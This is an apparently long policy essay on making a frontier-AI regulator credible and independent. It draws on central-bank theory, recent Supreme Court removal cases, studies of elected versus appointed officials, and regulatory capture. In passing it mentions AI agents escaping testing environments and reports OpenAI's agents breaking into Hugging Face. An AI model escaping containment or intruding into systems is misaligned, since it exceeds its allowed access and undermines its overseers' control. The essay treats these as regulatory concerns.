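Winter and Bullock left broad emergency powers out of their plan because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its enemies. Two months later the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models anyway, using a power meant for exports, so leaving out emergency powers does not guarantee restraint. Their plan relies on oversight by Congress and the White House to keep regulators from overreaching, which makes it a poor fit for an agency designed to resist the president. The time for waiting may also be over, since by October Bullock thought new bills should go further than the House bill.

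### An escape clause with a price

A strict limit can also include an override that officials will not use lightly. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Lohmann (1992) considered a government that appoints a strict central banker but can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. Lohmann found that society does best when there is some penalty, but not one so large that the government would never overrule the banker. The government then puts up with decisions it mildly dislikes and intervenes only when the stakes are unusually high.

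In the earlier example, a strict official blocks every failed model even though release is worth 10 to society. If the harm from releasing one is normally 8 but in rare cases 7, the government would gain 2 by overriding the block in a normal case and 3 in a rare one.

| Cost to the government of an override | Normal case (gain of 2) | Rare case (gain of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Overrides | Overrides |
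| Between 2 and 3 | Lets the block stand | Overrides |
| More than 3 | Lets the block stand | Lets the block stand |

Only the option in the middle row gives the right amount of flexibility. It also means nobody has to verify the government's estimate of the harm, because the government has to pay to act on it.

The developer now knows that a failed model will sometimes reach the market. Let r be the probability that a failure turns out to be the rare case. As before, a developer that does the safety work earns 10 − 2 = 8. Without the work, the model passes half the time, and when it fails, it now still earns 10 with probability r. The developer's average earnings without the work are

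½ × 10 + ½ × r × 10 = 5 + 5r

This is less than 8 as long as r is below 0.6, so the escape clause can apply to more than half of all failures before the developer stops doing the safety work. But a developer with good lobbyists might convince the government that its case is always the rare one, which would raise r.

In Lohmann's model the government never uses its power to override the central banker, because the banker can see when an override is coming and gives way just enough to prevent it. An AI official in the same position would release the AI model with a harm of 7 herself. An unused power to override may therefore have influenced many decisions, which makes its effects hard to study.

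Several countries have laws that resemble Lohmann's escape clause. New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 let the government publish an order replacing the central bank's goal of price stability with another economic objective for up to 12 months. In Canada, the finance minister can give the governor of the central bank a written directive after consulting the governor and getting the cabinet's approval. The directive must be specific, apply for a stated period and appear in the official gazette, and it must go before Parliament within 15 days. Parliament added this power in 1967, a few years after a public quarrel over monetary policy ended with the governor's resignation.

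The Bank of England Act 1998 sets a stricter condition. The Treasury may direct monetary policy only if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. Its order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve, and in any case after three months. No government appears to have used any of these powers. The main deterrent is publicity, since a minister who overrules a respected central bank will have to explain why to Parliament, voters and investors.

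Congress could write a similar clause for an AI agency. A president who wanted to release a blocked model would have to sign a public order, give reasons and ask Congress to approve it. But publicity might harm a president much less in AI policy, because an override does not immediately push up interest rates on government debt, and the president could keep the most important evidence secret. If the blocked model was popular, an override might even win votes.

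Overriding a block would also have to become harder as the stakes rise. If a model was worth 100 and its expected harm was 80, overriding the block would gain 20, and a procedure that reduced that gain by only 2 to 3 would deter nobody. Congress could require a public order to override a block on an ordinary model, and votes in both houses for the most capable ones.

A British override can take effect at once and lapse 28 days later because a central bank can reverse a change in interest rates. A developer that published a model's weights during those 28 days could never get them back, so for AI, Congress would have to give its approval before the release.

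## Whether the law allows an AI regulator to be independent

A president who can dismiss the head of an AI agency has little need for a formal power to override its decisions, because he can replace any official who blocks a model he wants released. For much of the past century, Congress limited this power at some agencies by allowing presidents to dismiss their heads only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids such protection at agencies that exercise executive power, but it made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day. Congress almost certainly could not give this protection to the heads of a commission that wrote rules for AI developers and blocked dangerous models.

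### From Humphrey to Slaughter

In 1933 President Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two years into a seven-year term. The statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt had alleged none of these. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the estate. It accepted that presidents may dismiss purely executive officials at will, but it described the FTC's work as "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative", done mainly to help the courts and Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, courts first read this ruling broadly, as allowing protection from dismissal for many kinds of boards,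 and narrowed it in more recent cases.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, but in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled against her and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. He reasoned that a president cannot do this alone and cannot answer for his subordinates unless he can remove them. Roberts argued that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789. He then said that the FTC executes the law when it writes rules with legal force, enforces them through its own hearings, and sues companies in federal court.

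Roberts also argued that voters need to know whom to blame. Although Kagan joined the dissent, he quoted her *Presidential Administration* on how insulating an agency from the president tends to give Congress more influence over it.

In dissent, Justice Sotomayor replied that the Constitution leaves the rules on dismissal to Congress and the president, who had been creating such commissions together for about 140 years. Presidents still influenced them by choosing the chair and shaping the budget. She feared that officials who could lose their jobs at any moment would favour the president's allies and punish his enemies. She named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the two models Khanna had in mind for AI, among the agencies now exposed.

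The majority's argument about blame is weaker for frontier AI than for most regulation, because voters may never learn that the president fired someone for acting on a classified finding.

### A commission with five members

Suppose Congress creates an AI commission whose five members serve staggered terms and can lose their jobs only for misconduct. The commission writes testing rules, decides whether each model has passed, orders developers to stop models that fail, and sues those who refuse. It would have all three powers on Roberts's list, each of which he described as executive. The staggered terms would not keep the commission independent, because under *Slaughter* a new president could dismiss all five members on his first day.

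The commission would probably keep its powers even if its heads lost their protection from removal. In earlier cases, the justices struck out only the clause that protected an agency's heads. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that they did not decide in *Slaughter* whether to do the same for the FTC. Congress could therefore vote for an independent AI commission and end up giving the president a new power to stop models. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, worried about this effect at existing agencies. Congress can delegate a power by simple majorities, but it needs two-thirds of both houses to take the power back if the president vetoes the bill. A careful drafter would specify in the statute what should happen if a court struck out the protection, for example that the power to stop models would pass to judges.

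The majority left open whether Congress may protect from dismissal the judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. A tribunal that only heard disputes over test results might qualify, though the early signs are discouraging. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports that the day after the ruling, the justices declined to hear an appeal from a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which mostly decides civil servants' employment cases. That set no precedent, but it left in place a lower court's ruling that the president could dismiss her.

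### The Federal Reserve exception

In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents. The law allows a president to dismiss a governor only "for cause", and no president had tried before in the bank's 111-year history. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices let her stay in office while her case continues, because Trump had not explained the evidence, offered her a way to respond or given her a deadline. They did not accept that a social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" met these requirements. They did not decide whether the allegation was true or serious enough to justify dismissal, and Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out that Trump could try again.

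The government had not disputed that Congress could protect the Federal Reserve's governors. Justice Thomas disputed it, and the majority replied by citing the history of the first two national banks. Congress chartered the first in 1791, and its directors answered to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton had argued that even the suspicion of political manipulation would undermine confidence in that bank. The president appointed only five of the 25 directors of the second bank, which Congress chartered in 1816. The majority treated the Federal Reserve as a successor to these banks and held that monetary policy "should not be subject to political interference".

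Hamilton's point resembles the modern argument about credibility, which also applies to AI. But the exception rests on the Federal Reserve's historical precedents, and an AI commission has no obvious precedent from the 1790s. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the justices may look for founding-era precedents when they judge other agencies. Sotomayor asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy. Justice Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in both majorities, so another exception would most likely come from persuading those two and the three dissenters in *Slaughter*.

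Congress might try to use the exception by putting AI control inside the Federal Reserve, which already has protected governors and its own income. In a footnote, the Supreme Court majority in *Cook* declined to suggest that Congress could give the bank new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Checking whether a model can help build a biological weapon is far removed from setting interest rates. According to Jones Day's *SCOTUS*, Barrett questioned whether even the bank's existing regulatory powers are all closely enough connected to monetary policy.

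The Federal Reserve could probably restrict how the banks it supervises use a risky model, since that is part of keeping banks safe, but that authority would not let it stop a training run. Wider powers over AI would also give developers a reason to challenge in court its governors' protection from removal. That would put monetary policy at risk for an arrangement that probably wouldn't work.

### The protections that remain

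| Protection | Legal position | How a president could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal only for cause | Invalid for agency heads with executive power | He can dismiss them |
| Fixed, staggered terms | Valid, but only as a maximum | He can dismiss members early |
| Funding outside the annual budget | Valid | He can appoint a head who declines the money |
| Stop orders that only a judge can issue | Valid | He can tell officials not to ask for one |
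| Published findings by a body that serves Congress | Probably valid | He can ignore them |
| Control by a state agency | Unaffected by *Slaughter* | He can ask Congress to override state law |

Other safeguards are much less useful once the president can dismiss commissioners. Congress often reserves seats for members of each party, but a president can dismiss the other party's members, as Trump did at the FTC. The dissenting Supreme Court justices noted that the FTC had only two commissioners left.

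In *CFPB v. CFSA* (2024), a case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Supreme Court held by seven to two that Congress may fund an agency outside the annual budget as long as a law identifies the source of the money and its purpose. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, requested no money for the next quarter from the Federal Reserve, which funds the bureau. Congress later cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. A hostile appropriations committee could not withhold money from an AI agency that had its own levy, but the agency's head could still choose not to spend it.

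Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from a vindictive president better than it protects the public from a lenient one. A judge with life tenure can refuse a president who wants to punish a company he dislikes, but judges decide only the cases brought to them, and the majority in *Slaughter* placed the choice to sue at the core of executive power. In the earlier example, a developer did the safety work only if it thought the chance of a block exceeded 40%. If officials asked for an order after 60% of failures and a judge granted 60% of those requests, the chance of a block would be 36%, so the developer would skip the work.

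Congress could reduce this problem by letting state attorneys general or private citizens ask for the order too. But private citizens would have to show a concrete injury, which is difficult before a disaster has happened.

### Findings without orders

At the federal level, a body that tests models and reports its findings has the best chance of being independent. In *Slaughter*, the majority said that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions and cited an earlier ruling that treated investigating and informing as help of this kind. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, already works this way. The president cannot dismiss its head, the comptroller general, who serves for 15 years.

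An AI institute on this pattern could publish whether each model had passed, but Congress probably could not make its verdict binding. In the 1980s Congress told the comptroller general to calculate spending cuts, which the president then had to order. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that this was executive power, which Congress could not give to an official it could remove. A law that automatically blocked any model that failed the institute's tests would have much the same problem. Letting the institute force a developer to hand over its model could also raise it, so the Justice Department might have to enforce the duty to cooperate.

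Even a non-binding report can make it politically harder for a president to relent, if its findings are public. If the institute announced that a model had failed, a president who allowed its release would have to defend the decision in public.

Congress might also protect the testers themselves from dismissal. An 1886 ruling lets it limit the dismissal of lower-ranking officials appointed by the head of a department, and *Slaughter* left that ruling in place. Sotomayor doubted that the ruling would last, because lower-ranking officials exercise executive power too. Gorsuch cited a 2026 regulation that put tens of thousands of additional federal posts into a category with weaker protection from dismissal. If testers were in that category, they would have less protection when they had to report that an important model had failed.

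States have more freedom to make an agency independent, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers and not a governor's. They can also divide the power to appoint, as California does with the five-member board of its privacy regulator. The governor chooses two members, and the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative chambers choose one each. A similar AI board could set conditions for selling a model in California and for training one there. A developer could avoid some of these conditions by training in another state, and Congress could override them all.

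### What a private body may decide

Self-regulation might be another way around *Slaughter*, because the president cannot dismiss the board of a private body, but the Constitution also limits how much public power Congress may give to private organisations. A private body can generally help a government agency only if the agency keeps the final say.

FINRA met this limit when it began a fast procedure to expel a broker called Alpine Securities, which it accused of violating an earlier FINRA order. Alpine could have appealed to the SEC, but the expulsion would have taken effect first and probably put it out of business. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that this arrangement was probably unconstitutional, and barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The court allowed FINRA's hearing to continue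 and did not settle Alpine's broader claim that the government must appoint FINRA's hearing officers. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

By the same reasoning, a private AI body could test a model and recommend a halt, but if the halt threatened the developer's survival, a government official would probably have to approve it before it took effect. That would slow the body down in an emergency. The official would also answer to the president, so the body would not be independent in its most important decision. Letting the government appoint the body's board would not solve the problem, because the courts could then treat the body as part of the government and apply the rule on dismissal.

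This limit applies only to public power, so it would not affect a purely voluntary body like the one Anthropic, Google and OpenAI planned in September 2026.

### Who decides what the statute means

The courts have also reduced the discretion of agencies that do answer to the president. From 1984, under *Chevron* deference, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can give weight to an agency's expertise.

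If a statute covered "frontier models" without defining them, and a developer heavily modified an old model, a judge would now decide whether this made it a new frontier model. Under *Chevron*, the agency could have decided, and judges would have accepted any reasonable answer. The agency would keep more control if Congress wrote "frontier models, as the agency defines them", because *Loper Bright* allows Congress to delegate such choices explicitly. Judges would then check whether the agency had stayed within its authority and explained its reasoning properly. Judges still give agencies considerable leeway on facts, so *Loper Bright* affects which models a law covers more than whether a particular model failed its test.

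The end of judicial deference to agencies may make regulation more credible. An agency could once adopt one reasonable reading of a statute and switch to another after an election, and judges might accept both. A court's reading is harder for a new administration to change, so developers can plan around it. But an agency also cannot easily stretch an old law to cover a new danger. Presidents face the same constraint. In *Cook*, the majority cited *Loper Bright* when it rejected the government's claim that the president alone decides what counts as cause for dismissal.

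Gorsuch would go further. Now that the president controls the agencies, he wants judges to stop Congress from delegating broad lawmaking powers and to demand clear statutory authority for any extraordinary power. No other justice joined his opinion. If his view prevailed, a statute that required an agency to keep frontier AI "safe and secure" would be much more vulnerable in court than one that listed dangers and tests. It would then be legally risky in the United States to start with principles and add rules later, as Schuett and colleagues recommend.

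### Brussels and London

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through the office, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any national government, and the European Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. The office is therefore well protected from national governments, but not from the commissioners, who also promote European industry and negotiate trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

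Moving the work to a separate EU agency would raise a legal difficulty, because the EU's top court restricted the transfer of broad discretion to outside bodies in *Meroni* (1958). The court relaxed this restriction somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's securities regulator ban short selling (bets that a share price will fall) under closely defined conditions. An independent European agency could probably stop AI models too, if the legislation defined the conditions as closely. As in the United States, lawmakers would have to decide more in advance if they wanted an agency that politicians could not direct.

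Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models with the developers' cooperation and cannot block a release. Ministers can change its purpose without a new law, and in February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and narrowed its focus to security. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

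Parliament could protect the heads of a British AI regulator from dismissal as strongly as it liked, and no British court could strike the protection down. The regulator could therefore have more legal independence than any federal commission in the United States. But a later Parliament could remove the protection by an ordinary majority, which a British government usually has.

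## What insulation and elections have done to policy elsewhere

Legal independence is worth having only if insulated officials make different decisions from officials whom politicians or voters can remove. No country has tried both kinds of official on frontier AI, but researchers have compared them for central banks, electricity regulators and city treasurers, and have studied how elected judges behave as a vote approaches. Most of these comparisons are hard to interpret because the institutions were not randomly assigned. A country that badly wants low inflation may also want an independent central bank, so researchers may credit the bank with what the country would have achieved anyway.

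### Central banks and inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) scored the independence of central banks in 16 developed countries and compared the scores with each country's economic record from 1955 to 1988. Where politicians controlled the central bank, inflation tended to be higher and to vary more. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged about 3% inflation a year, while Spain and New Zealand, whose banks were among the least independent, averaged about 8%.

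Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. This fits Barro and Gordon's model, in which a central bank that cannot bind itself produces inflation and no extra jobs. It fits Rogoff's model less well, because he expected employment to swing more under a strict central banker, yet growth and unemployment were about as steady in countries with independent banks as elsewhere. A strict AI official might likewise do less damage in unusual cases than Rogoff's model suggests, although 16 countries is a very small sample for detecting such an effect.

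The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists several weaknesses in the early studies. Turning the wording of a statute into a number takes judgement. The data also mix years of fixed exchange rates, when a country had little freedom to choose its inflation rate, with years of floating ones. And independence may be only the immediate cause of low inflation, and itself the result of something else.

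In *Declarations Are Not Enough*, Posen (1995) argues that both central bank independence and inflation between 1950 and 1989 depended on how effectively each country's financial firms opposed inflation. People often make a similar argument about the general public, for instance that Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 wanted stable prices and so supported a central bank that would deliver them.

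An invented example shows how the simple comparison could mislead. Suppose ten countries have powerful financial firms and 3% inflation, ten have weak ones and 8% inflation, and central bank independence makes no difference in either group. If eight of the first ten and two of the second ten have independent central banks, the countries with independent banks average 4% inflation and the others 7%. A researcher who saw only those averages would recommend independence, but a country with weak financial firms that took the advice would still have 8% inflation.

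Posen draws roughly that conclusion, warning that making a central bank independent without political support may not reduce inflation over the long term. Later work by Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez is a little more encouraging. They studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave the central bank more independence. The effect was stronger in more democratic countries. Their sample is much larger, but the governments that passed such laws may still have been the ones already determined to control inflation.

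If Posen is right, an AI agency would need allies as well as a good statute. Some exist, since banks worried about AI-assisted hacking were among the firms that Treasury Secretary Bessent's plan was meant to satisfy. But banks also buy AI products and lend to the companies that build data centres, so they may support an AI regulator less reliably than they have supported low inflation. The developers that strict limits would hurt are few and rich, and they know what they would lose.

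### Nixon and the Federal Reserve

Studying one central bank over time avoids some of the problems of comparing countries. For *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) searched the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings, phone calls and other contacts with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton had 6.

A president may contact the Fed for advice in a recession rather than to apply pressure, so Drechsel builds his analysis around the second half of 1971. Nixon wanted easier money before the 1972 election, and he had 17 contacts in each quarter with Arthur Burns, the Fed's chair and an old friend. Burns wrote in his diary that the president would "do anything to be reelected". Burns's colleagues seem to have noticed a change too. Between Burns's appointment and the election, 20 of the 22 dissenting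 votes on the Fed's policy committee were for tighter policy. From the election until Nixon resigned, 12 of the 17 dissents were for easier policy.

Drechsel's statistical model uses quarterly data on presidents' contacts with the Fed, interest rates, prices, output and public finances. He defines a political pressure shock as one that raises contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and he assumes that such a shock explains most of the jump in contacts in late 1971. The model estimates that ten extra contacts in a quarter lower interest rates by about one percentage point and leave prices roughly 4% higher after several years. Nixon had 34 contacts in six months, and by this estimate half as many would leave prices almost 7% higher. Output and unemployment do not clearly improve.

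The estimates are imprecise. Drechsel's main version shows that prices rose only if he uses a 68% range of uncertainty, which is common in this kind of work but looser than the 90% or 95% that most fields expect. He also assumes that prices go up in the first two quarters, though not that they stay up. Other events may have mattered too. In August 1971 Nixon stopped other governments from exchanging dollars for gold, and *Discussion* (Handlan, 2024), a response to an earlier draft, raised the decade's many other shocks. To check whether other events of 1971 explain his result, Drechsel runs the model without the data on contacts and looks for a general inflationary shock in that year. That shock raises prices only briefly, whereas the effect of political pressure lasts. To avoid relying on a single presidency, he also adds Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s and finds similarly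 strong effects on prices. Even so, some historians think Burns needed little persuading, because he blamed inflation on trade unions rather than monetary policy.

In 1971 the law already protected Fed governors from dismissal without cause, but this did not prevent the episode. Nixon did not have to threaten to fire Burns, because he had chosen a friend and could call him whenever he liked. An AI agency with protected heads could fail in the same way, so Tucker's proposal that two separate authorities approve each appointment looks more useful.

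Drechsel also finds that political pressure raises expected inflation much more than an ordinary cut in interest rates does, and he thinks this is because the public can see the president pressuring the Fed. In the earlier AI example, a developer did the safety work only if it thought the chance of a block was above 40%. News that the president had called the regulator three times that week could push that estimate below 40%, whatever the regulator then decided. Publishing a log of such calls would discourage presidents from making them, but it would also reveal to every developer any calls they still made.

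### Utility regulators and investment

Fourteen American states elected their utility regulators in 1960, and 11 did in 1997. In *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, Besley and Coate (2003) used the difference between states to test their argument about unbundling, which predicts that regulators elected on a single issue will do more for consumers than regulators appointed by politicians. They compared electricity prices from 1960 to 1997 in about 40 states that never changed their method of choosing regulators, controlling for each state's costs and population.

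Households paid less where they elected the regulators. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley, 2002) estimates the saving at about $60 per household per year at 1992 prices. Elected regulators were also less likely to let companies pass rising costs on to customers. Earlier studies, which mostly compared states in a single year, had found little difference.

None of these states switched, so the study cannot show what happens to prices when a state starts electing its regulators. States with elections may differ from the rest in some other way that affects prices. *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies* (Guerriero, 2006) finds that states choose elections where regulators are less likely to expropriate investments that companies have already made, so populist regulation may be most common where it does least harm. The results also suggest that the effect of electing regulators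 may disappear once the analysis accounts for how states choose, though other estimates from similar data still show lower prices after such a correction.

Voters see a lower electricity bill within a month, but they may not notice for ten years if the company responds by spending less on its network. Besley and Coate found more power interruptions in states with elected regulators between 1984 and 1997, which may be a sign of lower investment. Besley also describes a study of electricity companies' bonds from 1979 to 1983 that found worse ratings where voters elected the regulators. Another study he describes found that life insurers' market value fell sharply after Californians decided to elect their insurance commissioner. The same California measure ordered cuts in some insurance prices, so the change to an elected commissioner may not explain the whole fall. None of these studies measures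 investment directly.

In the early years of American gas regulation, local politicians were tempted to cut prices once a company had laid pipes it could not take away, another case of the hold-up problem. Utilities lobbied to put state commissions in charge instead. According to Werner Troesken's history of the gas industry, which Besley cites, this helped cities attract private capital because companies expected state regulators to be more sympathetic to them. The commissions could have been both credible to investors and captured by the utilities, at the expense of customers who paid higher prices.

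The most direct evidence on investment comes from poorer countries. John Cubbin and Jon Stern studied electricity in 28 developing countries from 1980 to 2001. They scored each country on whether it had a regulatory law, whether the regulator sat outside a ministry, whether licence fees paid for it and whether it could pay its staff more than civil servants earn. Countries with higher scores had more generating capacity per person, and the effect grew for at least three years as regulators gained experience and a reputation. They controlled for privatisation, competition and lasting differences between countries. But a government that reforms its regulator is probably also making investment easier in other ways.

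All four of Cubbin and Stern's features appear in proposals for AI, so their finding supports the idea that insulation reassures companies with a lot of money to lose. An AI developer might be more willing to build an expensive secure testing site if it trusted the standard to last. But those countries' reforms were meant to produce more power stations, whereas a limit on frontier AI is not meant to produce more data centres. A regulator may also reassure investors because it is lenient.

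### City treasurers

Few voters know whether a city treasurer is doing the job well, which makes the job a closer parallel to testing AI models than setting electricity prices is. By default, most cities in California elect their treasurer, but the council can ask voters for permission to appoint one instead. *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers* (Whalley, 2013) compares cities where such a proposal narrowly passed with cities where it narrowly failed. If 51% voted for it in one city and 49% in another, luck probably decided which got an appointed treasurer, so the two should otherwise be alike, and this makes the study the closest to an experiment of any discussed here.

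Appointed treasurers reduced their cities' borrowing costs by 19% to 31%. *Elected Versus Appointed Policymakers* (Whalley 2010), an earlier version of the study, put the saving at 13% to 23% and attributed it mainly to refinancing old debt at lower interest rates. Refinancing takes expertise and constant attention to the market, and voters are unlikely to notice when a treasurer misses an opportunity. Elected treasurers had to live in the city and usually could have no criminal conviction, but they needed no financial training.

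Whalley checked whether the two groups of cities already paid different interest rates before the votes, and found no significant gap at the 50% vote threshold. But the sample is small, covering 36 referendums in 31 cities, and only 10 of the referendums passed. It also mostly captures the first few years after a change, when cities are likely to have a backlog of expensive debt to refinance. Whalley urges caution about applying the result elsewhere.

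Another reason for caution in applying the study to an AI agency is that appointed treasurers are professionals but are not insulated from politicians. The council picks them, and city managers can promote them or fire them for poor results. The study is good evidence against asking voters to choose the people who run technical tests, but it gives no reason to prefer an independent agency to a government department with equally skilled staff.

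### Judges before an election

Huber and Gordon's *Accountability and Coercion* (2004) analysed 22,095 Pennsylvania criminal cases from the 1990s and found that judges sentenced more harshly as their elections approached. It attributed at least 1,818 years of additional prison time to this effect. Because the study follows judges through their terms, its findings are largely unaffected by pre-existing differences between places that elect officials and places that don't.

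Huber and Gordon attribute the pattern to what voters know and hear about judges. Most voters know almost nothing about a judge's record, so a single publicised case can decide their opinion. They are also more likely to hear about a sentence that was too light than one that was too heavy. A judge who wants to keep the job is therefore safer being harsh, even if voters would prefer moderate sentences on the whole.

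Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, also used Pennsylvania data but found that judges with a reputation for strictness became more lenient before an election, while lenient ones became stricter. Both findings can be true if the lenient judges moved further or were more numerous. But the earlier finding suggests that elections make judges harsher, while this one suggests that elections move them towards the middle.

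Other researchers have found similar cycles in Washington, North Carolina and Kansas. A comparison across more states found no significant cycle in several of them, so Pennsylvania may not be typical. In Virginia, where judges are appointed, sentences did not get harsher on the same timetable. There is also no independent measure of the correct sentence. If voters want longer sentences than judges do, judges might be doing what the public wants in the months before an election.

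An elected AI commissioner would face a similar problem. Voters would notice a disaster more readily than the lost benefits of a blocked model, so she would become stricter as an election approached. If millions of people already used the model, though, blocking it would be the more noticeable decision, and she would have reason to delay it until after the vote.

### Which AI limits resemble these cases

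Elected officials in these studies responded to things voters could see quickly, such as a bill or a lenient sentence. Appointed officials did better at a technical job whose results voters rarely check, and probably at holding down inflation, where the benefits of a mistake come before the harm. The evidence on elected officials is stronger than the evidence on appointed ones, which depends heavily on ten California referendums and a correlation that Posen disputes. Which of these findings applies to a given AI limit depends on what voters would notice about it.

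| AI limit | What voters notice soon | What they notice late or never | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on a data centre's electricity | Their bills, and the building itself | Training that moves to another state | Utility regulators |
| Security rules for model weights | Almost nothing | Theft by a foreign government | City treasurers |
| Test for help with weapons or hacking | Delay to a product, if they were waiting for it | Attacks that the test prevented | Central banks and treasurers |
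| Stop order on a model in wide use | Loss of the service | Whether the order was necessary | Judges |
| Pause in training | Very little | Lost research, or a danger avoided | None of them is close |

In monetary policy and electricity, the popular decision is usually the lax one, at least in the short run, because people like cheap loans and low bills. With AI, the popular decision may be the strict one. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The CBS exit poll of November 2026 found that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good. The Trump administration, meanwhile, had mostly relied on voluntary promises.

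A president who gives in to voters' short-run wishes is a problem for a central bank because those wishes favour inflation, but an AI regulator who followed public opinion would probably be tougher than the White House has been. The unbundling argument helps explain why this gap between public opinion and White House policy can last. On this evidence, a separately elected body would set stricter limits than the president's appointees, and it might not need insulation from voters to do so.

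But Gallup's question was very general. It combined safety with data security and did not mention limits on training or how much development would slow. Gallup also did not ask respondents to give up a product they used every day. Opinion may have hardened since the survey, which came more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it could soften just as quickly if a government took away a popular model.

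An official who wants strict limits may also not know which ones are needed. One who follows public opinion might regulate AI's electricity use strictly but neglect whether an agent can escape from its testing environment, because only electricity use affects voters' bills. Pennsylvania's judges gave longer sentences before elections, but there is no reason to think they became better at deciding who was guilty.

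### Frequent results and rare disasters

These studies all measure things that happen often. Governments publish prices every month, households get regular electricity bills, cities report their interest payments every year, and Pennsylvania's courts passed thousands of sentences. A researcher can therefore see a difference between two kinds of official within a few years, and in principle so can whoever appoints them. But the most important limits on frontier AI are meant to prevent events that may never have happened before.

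Part of a central bank's job is to prevent a rare disaster, a financial crisis. According to an article from the Cato Institute, central banks in the later 20th century concentrated on managing the economy in normal times and paid less attention to lending that could stop a crisis. The crisis of 2007–09 forced them to take that older job seriously again. Independence did not cause the crisis, and dependent central banks might have done no better. But the independent banks, which had done very well on inflation, were poorly prepared for a financial crisis, partly because that risk was not being measured for them as inflation was.

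Even when one kind of AI regulator is much safer than another, a long record without a catastrophe can be weak evidence of which kind a country has. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year under one kind and 0.5% under the other. The chance of going 30 years without a catastrophe is then 74% under the first and 86% under the second. Somebody who started out thinking a country's regulator was equally likely to be either kind should, after 30 years without a catastrophe, be only 54% confident that it was the safer one.

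Statistics on disasters will therefore not settle which body should control frontier AI, at least not soon enough to matter. Near misses, such as agents that escape a test and do little damage, are much more common and could show sooner whether a regulator is doing its job. But researchers can count them only if the laboratories report them or someone else can observe them.

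## Whether the body can see inside the laboratories and resist them

Regulators cannot act on a near miss until they hear about it, and at present they mostly hear what the laboratories choose to tell them. An agency whose leaders serve long terms, and which has its own income and the legal power to stop any model, will still achieve little if its staff don't know which models exist, can't interpret the test results, or finish studying one model after the developer has trained the next. Agencies of several kinds have failed in these ways, including some that were independent by law.

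### Capture and the information gap

Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation and shape it to suit themselves. Each firm has a lot at stake, while most people have too little at stake to follow the details. Capture doesn't require bribery. An inspector may hope to work for the firm one day. She may also spend so long among its engineers that she comes to see problems as they do, which the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture.

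An inspector who resists pressure from a developer can still be wrong, because the developer knows more than she does. Suppose a dangerous model passes a certain test 30% of the time by luck. If she runs the test once, she has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing the model. If the developer runs it five times and sends her only the best result, the chance rises to 83%, because the model fails all five times only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A right to see every result would solve this problem only if she could find out how many times the developer had run the test.

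### Two nuclear regulators

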